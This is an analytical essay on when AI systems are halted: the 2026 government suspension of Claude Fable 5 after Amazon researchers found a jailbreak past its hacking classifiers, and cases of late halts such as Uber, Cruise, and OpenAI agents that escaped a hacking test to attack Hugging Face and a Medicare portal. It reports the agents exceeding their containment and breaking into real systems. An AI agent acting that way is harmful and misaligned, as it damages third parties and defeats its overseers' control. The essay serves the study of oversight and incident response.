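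Anthropic's next halt will be easier to study with its shares publicly traded, but economists will first need several months of ordinary trading to estimate how the shares move with the market.

### Before and after an incident

The halts differ in whether the system had already done something wrong and in whether people were using it.

| | After an incident | Before an incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Already released** | Tay, Galactica, Gemini's images of people, Apple's news summaries, the GPT-4o update | None |
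| **Not yet released, or in training** | OpenAI's training pauses, Anthropic's paused environments | The delays of GPT-6 Astra and Muse, the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

After an incident, a developer hardly has to justify stopping. The public has seen the racist messages or read about the attack, and most critics ask why the company didn't act earlier. A halt before an incident needs more explanation, but these developers stopped systems they hadn't yet released, so few people had reason to complain. OpenAI also delayed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of attacks by its other models, when the public was unusually ready to accept caution.

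No company described here chose to withdraw a popular product because of a danger that its users had never seen. A false halt of that kind would be the most likely to bring blame. The closest case is the retirement of GPT-4o, which angered users more than any other decision described here but had nothing to do with safety. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also took a released model away from its users, but a government ordered it.

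Developers may avoid such halts because they fear the reaction, as the claim about blame would predict. They may also seldom have a reason to halt, since tests catch some dangers before release and others are discovered only when something goes wrong. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need company records of times when staff proposed withdrawing a working product and managers refused.

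## The ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government suspended public access to Claude Fable 5, a working AI model that had been available for less than four days, because of a danger that few users had noticed. No developer had withdrawn a model like this for such a reason. The model became available again 19 days later, and people still disagree about whether the danger was real.

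Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, much as Mythos Preview had in April. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards against hacking included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

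### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the government then learned of it almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

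| Date and time in Washington | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | They give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
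| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the letter instead. If Axios has the sequence right, officials waited almost three hours after their deadline before they acted. They may have set the deadline to pressure Anthropic rather than because they expected an attack that afternoon.

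### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national anywhere in the world use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't tell the company to switch the models off. American export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers living there and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

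Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a further difficulty with companies that had built Anthropic's models into their own software. That software may pass on requests from employees in many countries without anyone logging in to Anthropic directly.

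Anthropic could have asked customers to declare that they were American, but it might have faced prosecution if some of them had lied. Cutting off an American by mistake broke no export rule, so it made sense to cut off everybody. The halt reached far more people than the order covered, and Anthropic and the government could each blame the other for the extra cutoffs.

Anthropic obeyed the order, though it may not have been lawful. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover software people use remotely, which is how nearly everyone uses Fable 5. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

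### Whether the alarm was false

Both sides accept that the technique got past a safeguard. They disagree about how much it would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. In its view, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution.

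This argument is about C_M, the extra harm from leaving a dangerous system running. If attackers can get the same help from a weaker model that is still available, stopping Fable 5 prevents almost no harm. C_M is then close to zero and the halt threshold is close to 100%, so even certainty that the bypass works wouldn't justify a halt.

However, the tests on weaker models show only that the examples in Amazon's report were easy. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The technique might have produced something that Haiku couldn't if it had been used on better-protected software. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic says that it exposed none of the model's distinctive abilities.

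Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This would be significant support because the same department had ordered the halt, but Anthropic is the only source for it. Safeguards that are strong in general can also still have one serious gap.

Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Security executives and researchers wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic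 crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people had signed the letter by 16 June. Many signers defend computer systems for a living, so they had also lost a tool they wanted.

Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, said that in a demonstration that week he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He meant that halting one model achieves little. Someone more worried could conclude that the weaker models should be halted too. Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about all the leading models.

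The government has published little to support its side. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, but he gave no evidence that any of them had. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, but could not establish why they suspected this. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. The Atlantic Council's later analysis, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, found no public disclosure of a specific threat and no explanation in the Federal Register, where the government often explains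 such restrictions.

The return of Fable 5 also doesn't settle whether the halt was a false alarm, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then. On the public evidence, the halt was probably a false alarm if officials feared only what Amazon had found, but it may have been correct if they had secret evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using the technique.

### A smaller halt

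Even if the danger was real, a response short of a shutdown might have been justified. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It could have searched the first three days of records for anyone else using the technique. It could also have blocked all requests related to computer security while it improved the classifiers.

Suppose that a full shutdown costs $500 million, that blocking security requests costs $50 million, and that either would prevent a $5 billion attack. With these invented figures, the halt threshold is about 9% for the shutdown and 1% for the block. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 5% should then have chosen the block, but they would have had to trust it to work just after Amazon had bypassed a similar one.

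The two sides also dispute who turned down a smaller halt. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

### Blame in several directions

Criticism of the government began within two days. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "simply cartoonish" and said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. French and British politicians complained that another country had switched off a tool their people were using. Most of this criticism targeted the administration as a whole, although the open letter was addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean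 Cairncross. When Lutnick announced the reversal, he presented it as the result of close work with Anthropic.

Officials said Anthropic had forced them to issue the order. One told Axios that "our hands were tied", a familiar way to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. Another said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports the same complaint from a senior official. These officials were blaming the company for a miss, even though nobody had shown that the model had harmed anyone.

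Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. By either account, officials had known the release was coming, so they had a reason to stress the company's conduct over their own.

Some observers also thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its Mythos models were. The government seems to have believed the company's warning about Mythos Preview, which critics had dismissed as hype.

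Amazon drew milder blame. One of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that staff were joking that the company had "snitched". The Decoder called it remarkable that a major investor would report Anthropic to the government. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, so Jassy was probably sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the danger. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether he expected anything like export controls.

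The order could discourage other warnings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. A researcher who expects a modest finding to cause a worldwide shutdown may not report it, and the next official considering a halt would then have less evidence.

### What it cost, and who paid

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Few of them could have come to depend on it in three days, and they could still use the company's other models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 and companies had been testing it, which suggests that most of the interrupted work was at an early stage. Businesses that had already built the model into their software had to find and redirect every call to it.

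The suspension's more lasting harm may be to trust in American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could find itself "unplugged overnight". Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for the sudden loss of an AI model.

Nobody has published a measured loss for Anthropic from the suspension. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) covers the prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, without putting a figure on the suspension. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that two revenue figures from about ten weeks apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension.

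Anthropic's losses from the suspension can still be roughly scaled from its revenue. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Losing 1% of revenue during the suspension would have cost Anthropic about $24 million. The actual percentage lost could be very small, because customers who switched to an older Claude model still paid Anthropic.

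The suspension also threatened Anthropic's plan to list its shares. The forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

No official or executive appears to have lost a job over the halt, and Lutnick had threatened penalties only if Anthropic disobeyed. But the company made promises to get the order lifted. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also offered staff and computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments extended earlier cooperation, so the suspension caused only part of the burden they placed on Anthropic.

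### The quarrel before the alarm

The government and Anthropic had been in dispute for months. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. Officials were also angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

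Amazon's report may therefore have given some officials a reason to do what they already wanted. A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But Fortune (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the new trouble as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic, so at least one member of the government saw the halt as good for his reputation.

An official who distrusts a company may think its product is more likely to be dangerous. The official may also care less about the company's losses, and so be willing to halt the product on weaker evidence. Either would lead to a quick order, and a single case isn't enough to tell which one did.

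The case counts against the idea that fear of blame always makes people halt too late. Officials stopped a widely used product about a day after Jassy's call, although they must have expected complaints. The case is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a company they liked. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, and OpenAI did so without an order. But GPT-5.6 had not yet reached the public, and OpenAI cooperated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bad relations. A better comparison would involve a similar alarm about a released model from a company the government trusts.

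### A classifier that blocks more harmless requests

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more.

Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called the safety margin. The idea is that a minor jailbreak may get answers to some of these requests without reaching anything dangerous. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and many users complained that it was too wide. Within four days, customers were therefore blaming the company for false alarms while the government blamed it for a miss.

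A low threshold makes sense when each false alarm costs little. Suppose a needless block wastes 50 cents of a user's time, while a harmful request that gets through does $5,000 of damage on average. The classifier should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If users send 100 million requests a day and the new classifier needlessly blocks one more in every thousand, together they lose $50,000 a day. That is far less than a worldwide shutdown costs, and no single user loses enough to complain much.

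Yet if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new classifier mostly blocks harmless requests, and its main benefit was ending the suspension. Anthropic now also has to consider that a miss could lead to another order, which gives it a reason to block more than the danger to the public would justify.

The 99% figure covers only this one technique. Even for this technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might notice so many attempts.

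### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that governments and companies had no shared standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The version it described on 30 June has four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do much more than with other available tools |
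| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill and few attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known |

The first two mostly measure how much harm a missed halt could cause. The other two measure how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, which affects whether there is time to investigate before halting.

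The way the scores are combined can greatly change how serious a jailbreak appears. Suppose one scores 0 out of 10 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 9 for ease and 8 for discoverability. Adding the scores gives 19 out of 40, which seems fairly serious. Multiplying them gives zero, which is closer to the expected harm because a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability does no extra damage, however easy it is to use.

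The scale also leaves out the harm that stopping would cause. The same score might justify blocking one kind of request but not cutting off a hospital's access. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but the June draft did not set a score at which a government should order a shutdown.

A scale alone wouldn't have prevented the quarrel on 12 June, because Anthropic would have scored the capability gain near zero and officials would have scored it high. To settle the difference, someone both sides trusted would have had to try the technique on harder software and compare the results with what weaker models could do.

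## AI systems that were not stopped in time

Officials suspended Claude Fable 5 before anyone could show that it had harmed somebody. Other AI systems killed a pedestrian, dragged another pedestrian along a street and broke into other organisations' computers before anyone stopped them.

### One second of waiting

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

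| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
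| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the wait began. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, although braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

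Besides delaying the braking, the software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that without the delay, but with both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. If it had braked as hard as the software allowed from the moment it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, a speed at which few pedestrians die.

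All of the harm in this case was 1.2 seconds away, so waiting for better evidence made less sense than it does when most of the harm would come later. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average, including the occasional rear-end collision, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. The car should then brake hard whenever the chance that it will otherwise kill someone is more than about 1 in 10,000.

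When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had removed the wait and let the car brake hard even if this would only soften a crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before, and the change might have caused more false alarms if the cars had still been driving at the old speeds.

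### The driver and the company

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

Uber had also removed other safeguards that might have stopped the car. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The company knew that operators used their phones. Its occasional video checks had caught 18 of them in under a year, and it had dismissed nine.

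Uber's managers could have suspended the tests. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed a warning to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and lawyers, according to Fortune (2018). SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". Miller was describing a high rate of accidents, which is harder to dismiss than one ambiguous alert, although hindsight can make a single ignored warning look more important than it did at the time.

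| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal case** | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment | No charges |
| **Punishment or payment** | Three years' supervised probation | A settlement with Herzberg's family |
| **Work** | Suspended, then laid off in May 2018 | Stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Arizona operation |
| **Time until the criminal case was settled** | Over five years | Under a year |

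In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. The NTSB adopted its report more than eight months later, but Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* links the prosecutor's decision to the NTSB's conclusion about Vasquez. Vasquez's case lasted until July 2023, when a judge accepted her plea (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

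The NTSB took a broader view than the criminal courts. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board doesn't assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

Vasquez, the person on duty, was the only one convicted, although engineers had decided months earlier how the car would respond to an emergency. A prosecutor could show a jury a video of Vasquez looking away. It would have been much harder to prove that an engineer acted criminally by adding a one-second wait, which the NTSB thought could be technically reasonable.

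### A taxi that stopped and started again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision and pulled the car over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

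The Cruise car had stopped correctly but then moved again to pull over, and nobody was on board to prevent it. Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in the road can block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about driverless taxis that stopped in the street. Nobody has shown that those complaints influenced Cruise's software, but blame for needless stops could lead a company to keep its cars moving.

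Cruise could also have halted its fleet the next day, when its staff had video of the dragging. Instead it kept its driverless taxis running until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its permit on 24 October.

Cruise's worst trouble came from not mentioning the dragging. It told the press and some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise later published findings from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired with GM. They said that in meetings on 3 October, Cruise staff had played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but had not pointed it out to officials. The DMV claimed that it saw only part of the accident, according to Luu, a blogger who paraphrased the law firm's report.

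Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the firm thought staff had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that wrongly blamed the taxi for the original collision, and it called the lost permit a "self-inflicted wound". The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

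Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November. The company then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports these departures and argues that one accident shouldn't have been enough to suspend operations. Smart Cities Dive adds that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the taxis the next month.

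Senior people left Cruise over an accident that injured someone, while prosecutors charged no Uber executive over a fatal one. Cruise's incomplete account of its accident probably explains much of the difference, because it gave regulators a reason to distrust Cruise's leaders personally.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability inside a closed environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

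Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at the source, but it didn't know what they were doing. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch without realising that the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI realised this only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

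OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a detector that could have led to a halt but didn't use it on this test. But almost every run in a hacking test looks like an attack, so the safeguards might have interrupted many harmless runs too. Knowing that they would have caught this attack isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI should have used them.

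OpenAI also asked the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research to study only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened in that week. But the review left out the warning signs that Axios reports from weeks earlier, when a halt might have prevented the attack, and the week after the attack that OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

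### Three months before Australia knew

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The table compares the dates of this incident with those of the Hugging Face attack.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-in** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
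| **OpenAI finds out** | 20 July | 11 August |
| **OpenAI tells the victim** | About 20 July | 10 September |
| **The public learns of the break-in** | 16 July | 24 September |
| **The public learns whose agents did it** | 21 July | 24 September |

By the time OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in, it was too late to stop the agent. But the weakness the agent had used was still there, and Australian officials couldn't take the portal offline to fix it because OpenAI waited 30 days to tell them. A company that keeps quiet about a missed halt can therefore prevent others from shutting down a system that is still vulnerable.

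Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to show that officials weren't especially quick either. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Officials took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email arrived, and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach four days after that.

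Officials also worried that OpenAI might make the incident public before they were ready. One of them planned to ask the company to say nothing without the government's agreement. OpenAI was responsible for the month that passed before it sent its email, but at least some officials were also content to delay the announcement.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts, and had now learned to warn people even with only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes the inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, as calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". Sam Altman declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

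Kwon gave the same kind of reason for waiting as Uber: both companies held back until they were surer of the danger. But an unnecessary warning would have taken Australian officials only a few hours to check. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had since warned the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

The political reaction was stronger than the known harm would suggest. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the government set up a taskforce and began considering whether to make companies report such incidents. The break-in also gave it another reason to propose an AI safety law in 2027.

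### Similar intrusions by other companies' models

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, and disclosed a fourth intrusion in September. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. At least one of Anthropic's other intrusions had stayed out of the news for about as long as the Medicare break-in, but California sued only OpenAI.

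The difference in treatment may be fair, since OpenAI had many more known incidents and its attack on Hugging Face was large. Timing may also have helped Anthropic and Meta, because by the time they disclosed their intrusions, the public already knew that AI agents could escape from tests, and OpenAI had become the main example. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem at every major AI lab, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

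### Lawsuits, inquiries and business as usual

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company endangered the public by building and testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. No court has tested these claims.

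Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". People who know an outcome tend to think it was foreseeable, so a court should ask what OpenAI's staff knew before July. The earlier warning signs could be very important evidence, especially if they differed clearly from the alerts that hacking tests produce every day.

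Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If each of the 80 alleged incidents were one violation, the fines would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends every day on computing to search its old records for further incidents. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misled customer as one, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost much more than any fine.

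Other officials have demanded answers without imposing a penalty. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states asking OpenAI for more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but that inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack, so it isn't clearly a response to the attack.

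Business continued in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks after the attack and GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter when it disclosed its first intrusions. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, or customers might not have cared about them. OpenAI lost time to the training pauses that followed, but it chose to pause.

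### What the critics objected to

Blame for a missed halt can cover three separate failures: not stopping a system that is doing harm, building or containing it badly, and telling people too late.

| Case | Failing to stop it | Poor design or containment | Late or incomplete disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Vasquez, convicted | Uber, in the NTSB's findings | Not a major complaint |
| Cruise | Little blame | Cruise, for the car's software | Cruise and its leaders; lost permit and a fine |
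| Hugging Face | OpenAI, for weak monitoring | OpenAI, in California's lawsuit | OpenAI, for taking about ten days to tell Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | Little blame | OpenAI | OpenAI; a public apology |

Only Vasquez was punished mainly for not stopping a system in time. In the other cases, most of the blame was for how the company had built or contained the system, or for what it told people afterwards. The closest case in 2026 is OpenAI's September delay, when an agent kept running after staff had seen the alert. California's lawsuit cites the delay, but as one part of a broader complaint about safeguards.

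Counting every lawsuit and hearing as blame for a late halt would therefore overstate how much people punish hesitation. An engineer could conclude from Cruise and the Medicare break-in that it is safest to report problems promptly, which she can do without halting anything.

Once an incident became public, the companies received substantial blame, and it came quickly. The Australian hearing took place 12 days after the prime minister announced the Medicare break-in, and California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash. Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before the public knew about the break-in.

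According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. If so, outsiders could not have blamed the company for about two thirds of them before the lawsuit. Some of those incidents may have been trivial, so the figure doesn't show how often serious misses draw blame.

In 2026 the blame was also collective. Bonta attributed the attack to "an internal culture at OpenAI", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Kwon apologised on the company's behalf, and no one appears to have lost a job over the intrusions. OpenAI has good reason to stop its agents earlier, but the people who monitor them have not seen a colleague publicly punished for failing to stop one in time.

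That could change as companies assign alerts to particular people. Nobody was watching the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, so nobody on duty could be blamed. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an engineer now has a deadline. If an agent seriously hurts someone while she hesitates, she will be in much the same position as Vasquez, even if the people who designed the test made the more important mistake.
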